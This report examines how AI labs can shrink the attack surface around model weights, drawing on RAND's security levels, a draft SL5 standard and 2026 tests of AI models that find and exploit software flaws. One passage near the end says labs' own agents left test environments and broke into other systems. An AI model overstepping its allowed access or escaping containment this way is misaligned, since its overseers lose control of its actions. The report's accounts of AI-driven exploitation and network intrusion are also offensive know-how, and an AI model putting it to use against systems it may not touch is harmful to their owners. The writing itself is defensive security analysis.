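# Reducing the attack surface of AI lab infrastructure against automated attackers

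## What is an AI lab's attack surface, and what do weight-security reports ask for?

Attack surface reduction makes a computer system safer by removing code, interfaces and accounts that an attacker could use against it. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, use it mainly to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A lab keeps its weights on large clusters of computers that run millions of lines of software, much of it written by people outside the lab. The lab's attack surface is all of that software, plus the interfaces and accounts through which an attacker could affect the system.

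Reducing an AI lab's attack surface has become urgent because AI systems can now find and exploit flaws in the software labs run, with little or no human guidance. This report calls such systems automated attackers. Four ways to reduce the attack surface involve changing the software itself: rewriting programs in memory-safe languages, packaging them in minimal images, building them as static binaries, and running less of the C library that most Linux programs depend on. Judging these methods requires knowing roughly where the model weights are stored, what surrounds them, and how a thief might reach them.

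### Why a copy of the weights is enough

The weights of a frontier model are the result of training, which takes scarce chips, a vast amount of data and a lot of research. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Later documents on the subject use RAND's vocabulary.

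A thief who copies the weights avoids all that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, but an expert may be able to work that out from the weights. The stolen model then runs outside the developer's monitoring and restrictions, and nobody can recall it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

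A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which helps the defender because moving them takes time and leaves traces on a network. It also helps that hardly anyone needs to read the weights, since customers need only answers and most researchers need only the results of computations. The architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorise it.

### The flaws an attacker looks for

An attacker without a password has to make the lab's computers do something their owners never intended. A flaw that breaks a system's security is a vulnerability, and a working way to use it is an exploit. Known vulnerabilities normally get an entry in a public catalogue, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, and each entry is called a CVE. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's vendor does not yet know about or has not fixed. An n-day is a publicly known vulnerability with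 a patch that some machines have not yet received.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic. Attackers reportedly used it for months before its disclosure in 2014, and RAND recounts that many systems stayed vulnerable long after the patch came out. Prompt patching would have prevented only the attacks that came after the patch. The period before a patch can be long. RAND cites a median of five years between an exploit developer's discovery of a zero-day and an outsider's discovery of the same flaw, though that figure dates from 2017, before AI systems were used to search for flaws.

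Heartbleed was also a memory error, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. A server would read past the end of a short message and send back whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include secret keys. Programs in C and C++ are prone to such errors because programmers must keep track of memory themselves. The rules of memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Go and Swift, prevent most of them.

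Those rules do not prevent logic bugs, which are flaws in what a program allows. For example, if a programmer leaves out the check on whether a user may open a file, the server will send that file to an attacker who requests it, without any memory error.

### What stands between an outsider and the weights

A customer's question to a chatbot reaches the lab through a public API, which accepts requests over the internet and returns answers. An inference server loads the model's weights into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and computes the reply. Only a few programs therefore separate anyone with an account from the weights in usable form. Inference servers have had serious flaws. One of RAND's examples is ShellTorch, which let attackers run their own code on TorchServe, a server for models built with the PyTorch framework.

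A scheduler decides which of the cluster's machines run which job, so whoever controls it can start programs on nearly any of them. Hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, exposed the administration consoles of Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, to the internet without a password. RAND also describes flaws in Ray, a framework many AI companies use to spread work across machines. Attackers used Ray to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency.

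The scheduler usually starts each job in a container, a partly isolated environment with its own files. Those files come from a container image, a package that holds the application, the libraries it calls and, very often, much of an ordinary Linux system that the application never uses. Most programs in the container reach the operating system through libc, the standard C library. The usual version is glibc; musl is a smaller alternative. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. All the containers on a machine normally share one kernel, so a serious enough kernel flaw lets an attacker in one container reach the others.

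GPU drivers pass work from the kernel to the chips. RAND considers them a weak spot because severe flaws turned up in them at a high rate and, in 2024, no public bounty programme paid outsiders to look for more. Firmware, the code built into chips and circuit boards, sits below the drivers, and some of it runs before the operating system does. In January 2024 researchers disclosed PixieFail, a set of flaws in network code that many manufacturers' firmware shares. An attacker on the local network could use them to run code on a machine. Every manufacturer had to issue its own fix, and the flaws became public before all of them had done so.

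A training cluster has much the same stack. It doesn't need the public API, but researchers log in to it, write new code every day and save intermediate copies of the weights, known as checkpoints. RAND treats leftover checkpoints as a separate danger, since people don't guard copies they have forgotten.

Attackers can also bypass the lab's own stack by going through employees' home computers, vendors or software suppliers. Attackers breached LastPass, a password manager, through a media program on an employee's home computer that had gone without an available patch for more than two years. They then logged the employee's keystrokes to obtain a password. In 2022 a criminal group broke into a vendor of Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and reached 366 of Okta's customers. Attackers also planted a malicious package among the components of PyTorch's prerelease version, and the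 package extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it.

### Four ways of leaving less to attack

Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language removes most of its memory errors, but the program stays about as large and keeps its logic bugs or gains new ones. A Rust program may also contain unsafe code, which is marked sections where the programmer must guarantee memory safety because the compiler doesn't.

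A minimal image contains little beyond what one application needs. Leaving out unneeded programs eliminates their vulnerabilities and gives an intruder fewer tools to use.

A static binary is a program file that contains the library code it needs. Most Linux programs look for shared libraries on the machine each time they start, which gives an attacker a chance to substitute a doctored library. Static building removes that step, but the library code remains inside the program. Developers can remove some of the C code that nearly every Linux process carries by using musl, a smaller implementation of the C standard library (libc), or by writing programs that reach the kernel without a C library.

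All four change software on machines that the lab controls. A phished password or a bribed technician passes them by.

### Thirty-eight ways to the weights

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to a model's weights, and grouped them into nine categories. It interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists, security staff from frontier labs and people who study insider threats. It also searched for evidence that attackers had used each vector in the real world.

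| Category | Vectors | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | N-days, known flaws without a full patch, single zero-days, zero-days in bulk |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, guessing passwords, finding exposed keys, widening access already gained |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Broken encryption, backdoors, code flaws in access control software, stolen master secrets |
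| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Misconfiguration, extra copies of data, weaker alternative logins |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine learning software, tampering with its supply chain, prompts that trigger code, two ways of reconstructing a model from its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Crossing into isolated networks, leaked signals, wiretaps |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted USB devices, stolen laptops, armed break-ins, military takeover |
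| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Equipment and services, third-party code, vendors with access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates |

The four software measures apply directly to seven of the 38 attack vectors: all four in the top row, plus code flaws in access control software, flaws in machine learning software, and third-party code. This rough count probably understates the measures' value, because attackers chain vectors together. RAND describes running unauthorised code as a key tool in stealing credentials and in supply chain attacks.

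The experts also estimated each vector's chance of success in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. For social engineering, or tricking people, they put it at 40 to 60 per cent for amateurs and above 80 per cent for organised criminals and anyone stronger. For exploiting a code flaw in the access control system, they put it at 20 per cent or less for amateurs and lone professionals, and at 60 to 80 per cent only for the strongest states. By these estimates, a low-skilled attacker in 2024 was more likely to succeed by tricking someone than by exploiting a code flaw. The figures are rounded opinions about conditions at the time. Automated attackers supply skill at finding bugs, so the estimates for code flaws are probably the most outdated.

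RAND sorts attackers into five classes by "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level to match each. The top three levels each require a set number of independent security layers, meaning defences that the lab expects to hold even if every other defence has failed.

| Attackers | Rough size of one operation | Level that should stop most of them | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
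| OC1, amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | None specified |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | None specified |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Two |
| OC4, leading state agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 | Four |
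| OC5, the top states' highest priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, access built up over decades | SL5 | Eight |

The levels have since become reference points for company policy. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for a hypothetical developer. In it, METR asks for at least SL3, and for a higher level where a model poses greater risks.

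Automation makes the classes less reliable, though, because they measure attackers in people, weeks and dollars. Someone with $10,000 and a capable model may be able to search far more code than the lone professional described in the OC2 definition. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, warns that AI models will increasingly empower less-resourced adversaries. A lab that defends at SL3 because it expects criminals could therefore face criminals who are as good at finding software flaws as attackers in the next class up.

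### What the security levels demand of software

RAND calls aggressive reduction of the attack surface "the key theme" of SL3. The study quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who holds that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". On this view, the lab's mistake is leaving a large program exposed, and it hardly matters which bug an attacker finds there. Automation strengthens the argument because an inexpensive search that can run continuously finds more of the bugs that exist.

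The strictest requirements apply to code that handles the weights. At SL3, even authorised staff may work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard. RAND accepts several designs for these interfaces, including a cap on outbound data. Code that handles the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little external code as possible, and any external code it does use should be well established.

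RAND also warns that functions that look harmless can leak a model's weights. Code that returns the single weight at a given position reveals almost nothing each time it runs, but an engineer can run it repeatedly until they have extracted the whole model. This works without any memory error, so even a flawless Rust version would leak the weights. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) fails the SL3 test because it gives full access to the weights.

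SL4 has to withstand the routine operations of the world's leading state agencies. At this level, the remaining attack surface must be small enough for people to harden, review, monitor and test all of it, often by hand. For machines with sensitive access, RAND suggests Chromebooks, QubesOS (an operating system that keeps a user's activities in separate compartments) or Bottlerocket, a pared-down Linux for running containers. These are similar to the minimal image. A machine with little software on it has fewer bugs and is easier to monitor, because unusual behaviour stands out.

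SL4 also adds strict allowlisting, which means a machine runs only approved software. Approval normally requires a thorough security review, and RAND says popular machine learning platforms would probably fail one because they depend on so many other packages. A lab would have to put very great effort into securing them or build its own. RAND names CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs), TensorFlow and PyTorch as examples of infrastructure that can have too many dependencies, or too flexible a design, to secure reliably, so the attack surface of the software closest to the weights is among the hardest to reduce.

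Another SL4 demand limits what any of the four measures can achieve. At the most critical points, RAND wants the essential protections built into specialised hardware, because it doesn't trust software or general-purpose hardware to provide them. By that standard, a clean rewrite is useful but not a sufficient defence. At SL5, a lab would take software only from its own engineers or from an extremely reliable source, such as the national security community, and would keep a team of top specialists searching for zero-days. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach.

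The number of independent layers required depends on how many zero-days the attacker is expected to have. Two layers should withstand an attacker who occasionally has one. The requirements of four and eight layers are for attackers who have many or can produce them quickly. RAND notes that defending against someone with two zero-days is very different from defending against someone with 50. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the whole system is counted as having failed.

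Under this definition, two containers on one machine do not count as two layers, because a single flaw in the shared kernel can compromise both. Rewriting code or using a smaller image is worthwhile because it makes an existing layer less likely to fail, but it does not add another layer.

Strong defences against one category of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. In RAND's example, spending more on defences against unauthorised code does nothing to stop attacks that use physical access or human intelligence. One badly guarded extra copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

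The reliability of the upper benchmarks is debatable. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what it takes to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The benchmarks are based on the considered judgement of professionals, not on experiments.

### The SL5 draft standard

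The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, is trying to develop RAND's top security level into a standard that labs could meet by 2028 or 2029. Engineers from frontier labs, government security specialists and data centre companies take part. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft, version 0.1, of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March. It supplements NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency that high-security organisations commonly use. The online edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on June 4 and lists 43 controls.

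Under the draft, a lab's whole SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. Within this network, weight enclaves are isolated further and hold the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run, fine-tune or study a model. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The SL5 Task Force's June edition keeps both restrictions.

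Thiergart and colleagues write that an enclave may contain "only minimal necessary software". Everything is denied by default and permitted only by exception. Before a program may run there, it must pass testing suited to a nation-state opponent and receive a cryptographic signature, which lets a machine verify that nobody has altered the code. The AI chips also check signatures, including those on the small programs that carry out individual operations. Researchers may not use interactive coding environments inside an enclave, so they can't type a few lines there to see what a model does. Elsewhere on the SL5 network, researchers and AI models conducting research may run code that has not passed full human review, on confined machines with few privileges.

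The arrangement imposes strict controls where the weights are kept and lets research continue around them. It does not solve the problem with machine learning platforms, because training takes place inside the enclave and the frameworks, drivers and kernel it needs all count as necessary software. Air gaps can also fail. An expert told RAND that unintended communication with the internet occurred about 300 times a year on isolated classified networks.

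### Do the documents ask for memory-safe languages or static binaries?

RAND's five benchmarks do not require labs to write anything in a memory-safe language, build static binaries or cut down libc. The closest items are at the two lowest levels, where SL1 includes processor features that reduce the impact of some memory errors and SL2 includes following NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. Any advice about languages would have to come from outside guidance like that framework.

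Thiergart and colleagues do not ask for Rust or static binaries either. Their closest control covers custom development of critical components when the supplier risk is unacceptable, and it requires the lab to keep the source code, build scripts and tests so that it can maintain those components. A lab could write them in Rust, but the draft does not specify a language. Its signing rule does not distinguish static binaries from others.

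The two documents give more support to minimal images. Neither names them as a requirement, but both call for what minimal images provide. RAND does so in its rule on code that touches the weights and in the pared-down systems of SL4, and the Task Force does so in its rule on enclave software.

The omissions reflect the reports' limited scope, not a judgment that the missing topics are unimportant. Thiergart and colleagues confined the first draft to things that a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The Task Force had a working group on software security, but the draft's architecture covers network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security, so a later revision will presumably cover much of that group's subject. RAND offers its benchmarks for calibration and says they are not a complete standard.

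Under the enclave rules as written, a lab could run decades-old C programs if it needed them and they had passed testing and signing. Rewriting everything in Rust would not bring a lab up to SL2 if its researchers kept the weights on their laptops.

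## How well can AI systems find and exploit vulnerabilities?

To steal weights through software, an attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit, and then usually move from the first machine to the ones that hold the weights. An attacker who waits for a patch can skip the search, because the patch shows where the flaw was. AI systems are better at some of these tasks than others, and a defence that hinders one task may not hinder another.

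Most of the systems tested in 2026 are agents, meaning language models that run tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Their success rates are hard to compare because tests differ in whether they supply the source code, whether they switch off the target's defences, and whether they count a crash as a success or require full control of the machine. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers on such agents and found that the methods of assessment were often not comparable.

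### Finding flaws

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected companies and open-source developers because the model could be used to attack other people's software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple search method. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy discarded reports of trivial problems.

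A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over the network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the relevant cost is the total for all the runs. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a heavily tested video library, cost about $10,000. The model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg that every automated tester and human reviewer had missed. Based on RAND's budgets for each class of attacker, attackers with far less money than a state could afford searches like these.

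Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can automatically confirm that they are real. The large share of memory errors in their results therefore reflects what they looked for. The model also found logic bugs, including some in widely used cryptography libraries.

Anthropic then gave about 50 partners access to the model to search their own code, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports a total of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity after about a month. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

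A separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of how reliable the findings are. The model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 91 per cent to be real and 62 per cent to be high or critical. If that sample is representative, the scan found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

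Fixing the bugs went slowly. By the time of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed bugs. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier was suspicious of these numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called it weird that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic would not release details. The rate was low partly because many of the reports were still within the 90 days that developers customarily get before a flaw becomes public, and because some projects fix flaws without announcing it. Companies repairing their own code were much faster, patching over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus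 4.7, a publicly available model. An AI lab can work at that speed on code it wrote itself, but it has to wait for outsiders to patch the Linux kernel, the GPU drivers and most of its libraries, or maintain its own patched copies.

Schneier also denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla's count suggests that it is, but he is right that finding serious flaws doesn't take a restricted model. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) combined the older Claude Opus 4.6 with conventional testing tools and found around 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, which has over 30 million lines of code. More than 20 of the bugs have CVE entries so far. Google has tested the kernel continuously with automated tools since 2016, yet one of the new flaws went undetected for four years.

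### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Mythos Preview's lead over older models is much clearer in exploit writing. Anthropic had earlier asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

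Two academic benchmarks show a similar jump. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, ran the Claude models on both:

- ExploitBench uses 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, and it has to run code of its own despite V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain exactly this kind of flaw. Over six attempts at each vulnerability, Mythos Preview succeeded on 21 of the 41. No other model succeeded even once in the same set-up, though one managed two with private tooling.
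- ExploitGym uses 898 patched vulnerabilities in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Models get two hours per task, and the main results are for targets with certain defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, or 17 per cent, against 15 cases for Opus 4.6. Its total rises to 226 if one counts the times it got in through a different flaw.

The success rate was lower on the test with weaker defences. However, the benchmarks use different targets, time limits and numbers of attempts, so comparing their success rates doesn't show how effective the defences are.

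The results on operating systems are more relevant to an AI lab. Mythos Preview found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another free operating system. This took several hours, with no human help after the initial request. The exploit gave anyone who could reach the server over the internet complete control of it.

Linux was harder to exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found many memory errors in the kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but could not turn any of them into a working exploit, even after several thousand scans. They attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. The model did write several local exploits, which let someone with an ordinary account take over the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it did this by chaining two, three or four vulnerabilities. Local exploits matter a great deal in a training cluster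 because jobs share a kernel.

In an October paper, Bajaj and colleagues describe how they used an Opus 4.6 agent to exploit one of their Linux flaws on a modern, hardened system. They gave the agent a collection of known methods and guided it through the harder steps, but a safety check in the kernel kept stopping the attack. After the agent had spent two days trying to get past the check, a human expert saw a way to do it using an unrelated part of the kernel. With some further correction, the agent finished the exploit, which won a $10,000 bounty from Google. The researchers conclude that exploiting complex flaws in hardened Linux still requires human expertise at critical steps.

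They also argue that the earlier success against FreeBSD was easier than it sounded. By their account, FreeBSD ships without two common protections. Stack canaries are values that reveal when a program has written past the end of a buffer, and kernel address space layout randomisation (KASLR) puts the kernel's code and data at unpredictable places in memory. Carlini and colleagues say instead that FreeBSD has canaries but the vulnerable code lacked them, though they agree that neither protection hindered the model. The FreeBSD exploit is therefore poor evidence of how the model would perform against a well-configured Linux machine.

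The conclusion about human experts was out of date by the time it appeared. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and in April Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview wrote local Linux exploits unaided. One of these bypassed KASLR and other hardening, and it took under a day and cost less than $2,000 to write. The two Linux exploits they describe in full need a special network permission that most hardened machines withhold, but they say they have others of similar complexity that don't. The remaining limitation is the failure to attack Linux remotely, which newer models may also have overcome.

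### Turning a patch into an exploit

Once a patch is public, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. This used to be slow work for specialists, and the delay gave defenders time to update. A 2020 analysis of 25 patched vulnerabilities by the security company Mandiant found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li et al., February 2026) tested whether an AI agent could write programs that trigger known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The study used 100 vulnerabilities that people had already exploited for Google's bounty programme. For each one, the agent received the patch, the kernel's source code and a virtual machine running the unpatched version. It had no internet access and up to ten hours to write a working program. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent succeeded in 56 per cent of cases in a single run,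 and repeated runs raised the total to 64 per cent. An average attempt, including failures, took 19 minutes and cost about $4.

Success in this study meant crashing the kernel, which proves that an attacker can reach the flaw but doesn't give them control. The success rate stayed above half for vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training data ended, so remembering published exploits can't be the main reason the model succeeded, though it might have helped.

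*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models could progress from a crash to a full exploit. The models had source code for 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, but only compiled programs for 21 patches to the Windows kernel. They had three tries at each task.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: triggered the flaw (of 18) | 11 | 14 |
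| Firefox: working exploit | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: triggered the flaw (of 21) | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: full control of the machine | 0 | 8 |

The two models were fairly similar in their ability to trigger flaws but differed widely in their ability to exploit them. Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each.

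Even good patching is slow by comparison. Mozilla publishes its source code during development, so fixes are visible before users receive them. For the Firefox patches in the study, the median wait was 19 days. Microsoft's automated service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of enrolled devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Vendors' advice about which patches are urgent may also mislead. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and took full control of the machine with one that Microsoft had put in the lowest category.

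Xiao and colleagues tested only one step of a real attack, in which an attacker must also find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid notice. The Firefox tests ran on only the browser's JavaScript engine, and the Windows exploits require the attacker to already have an ordinary account.

A lab that runs Linux can wait longer for a fix than users of either of these products. Pu and colleagues cite research showing that kernel fixes often take dozens of days to get from the main version of Linux to the distributions people install, and that some take more than half a year. During that time, anyone can read the patch. The SL5 draft's tests for enclave software could add to the delay, since security patches are software too. The enclave's isolation makes a known flaw harder to reach, but a lab would still need a fast way to deploy urgent patches, or a system small enough that few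 patches apply to it.

### Moving through a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, begins after the intruder has gained access to the network, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The same version completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

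Those networks were easy targets because they had no defenders or defensive tools, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI as saying of the first version of Mythos Preview in April that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

AISI therefore built harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the results for the hardest so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps worked on it, and Britain's National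 Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. The NCSC responded with a blog post addressed to all organisations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

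Zero Energy largely answers the question AISI left open in April, because good configuration alone did not stop these models, but it does not cover active defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A company network also differs from a training cluster, where a thief still has to get terabytes of data out.

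AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the test with the released version. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview made. If they do repeat it, attackers with no access to a leading lab's models will have comparable abilities within about half a year.

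The leading models are quickly getting better at security tasks. AISI tracks the length of task they can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

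An automated attacker may start inside the lab, although all these tests assume one that comes from outside. AI labs have disclosed that their own agents left test environments and broke into other systems, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes AISI's own incident as one of several across the sector.

### Defences that slow an attack and defences that rule it out

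Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that stop even a patient attacker from those that only make an attack tedious, for example by forcing the attacker through many fiddly steps. The second kind worked well while the people who could do those steps were few and expensive. A model can do them quickly and in many copies at once, so Carlini and colleagues expect defences that rely on "friction rather than hard barriers" to become considerably weaker.

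The distinction is useful, but their own examples show how hard it is to apply. They name as hard barriers KASLR and W^X, a rule that a program can write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but not both. Yet Mythos Preview repeatedly got past KASLR by first using another vulnerability that revealed where things were in memory. It also found a case in which the kernel reveals one of these locations by design. In practice, KASLR forces the attacker to find one more flaw. That is a serious obstacle when flaws are scarce, and it may be part of the reason the remote attacks on Linux failed, but it becomes a smaller obstacle as AI systems find flaws more easily.

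Other defences looked like hard barriers until a better attacker got past them. Mythos Preview got through V8's sandbox in about half the cases, while the sandbox stopped every other model that ran in the same ExploitBench set-up. A single idea from a human expert was enough to get past the kernel check that had held up Opus 4.6 for two days. A failed attack shows only that a particular attacker did not get in, so testing can't establish that a barrier is absolute unless there is also a reason why the attack cannot work.

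Some of the measures that labs are considering can, within limits, stop even a skilled attacker. Nobody can exploit code that is not on the machine. A memory-safe language rules out most memory errors because the compiler rejects programs that contain them, though Mythos Preview has found one in the unsafe code of a virtual machine program written in such a language. A hardware limit on outgoing data still applies after an intruder has taken over the software, provided the limiting device itself is sound. Xiao and colleagues, who studied patches, call reducing the supply of bugs a more durable fix than patching faster. They suggest moving critical components to languages like Rust and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit.

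Removing the programs an intruder would use, such as command shells and download tools, would probably only slow down the models that solved Zero Energy, because they built tools when they needed them. That delay can still give defenders valuable time to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours on an unmonitored network, so a security team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour would have had about 14 hours to shut it out.

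## What share of vulnerabilities and break-ins comes from memory errors?

Memory-safe languages are one of the few defences that remove a whole class of flaw, so their value to a lab depends partly on how many flaws belong to that class. Memory errors account for about 70 per cent of flaws in Microsoft's products and the Chrome browser, and people who argue for rewriting old software usually cite that figure. Across all kinds of software, memory errors make up about a third of the flaws that attackers have recently been caught using. Most break-ins with a known starting point did not begin with a software flaw.

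### Where the 70 per cent comes from

About 70 per cent of Microsoft's security updates had fixed memory errors, according to a talk Matt Miller gave at the BlueHat IL security conference in February 2019. Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety* gives the period as the previous 12 years. The talk drew on the records of Microsoft's security team, which has assessed every reported vulnerability in the company's products since 2004, according to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019).

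Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) gives memory errors as a share of all the vulnerabilities that Microsoft fixes and lists as CVEs, whether severe or not. That share had hardly changed in more than a decade, despite code review, training and automated analysis. Outsiders could not easily check how Microsoft classified them, because the company used a private scheme until *Toward greater transparency* (April 2024) announced a switch to the industry standard.

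The second source is Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built. Chromium's *Memory safety* reports an analysis, published in May 2020, of 912 security bugs found since 2015. All were of high or critical severity and affected the version that ordinary users run. About 70 per cent were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it.

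The two figures match, but Microsoft's includes minor flaws and Chromium's does not. Of the 130 Chrome flaws rated critical from March 2019 onwards, 125 (96 per cent) were memory errors. Counting only the worst bugs in a C++ program will therefore give a higher share of memory errors than counting all of them.

Both products consist largely of C and C++, which leave memory safety to the programmer. *Secure by Design*, by the Google engineers Rebert and Kern (2024), applies the 70 per cent figure only to severe vulnerabilities in large code bases of that kind. It reports a share of 16 to 29 per cent for Google's own servers, including services written in memory-safe languages such as Go, Java and Kotlin. The range is wide because Google was unsure of the severity of many memory errors found by its automated testing. Google (2024) says that a large portion of its code is in memory-safe languages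 and most of the rest is in C++. A company with hundreds of millions of lines of C++ can therefore still have a share below a third on its servers.

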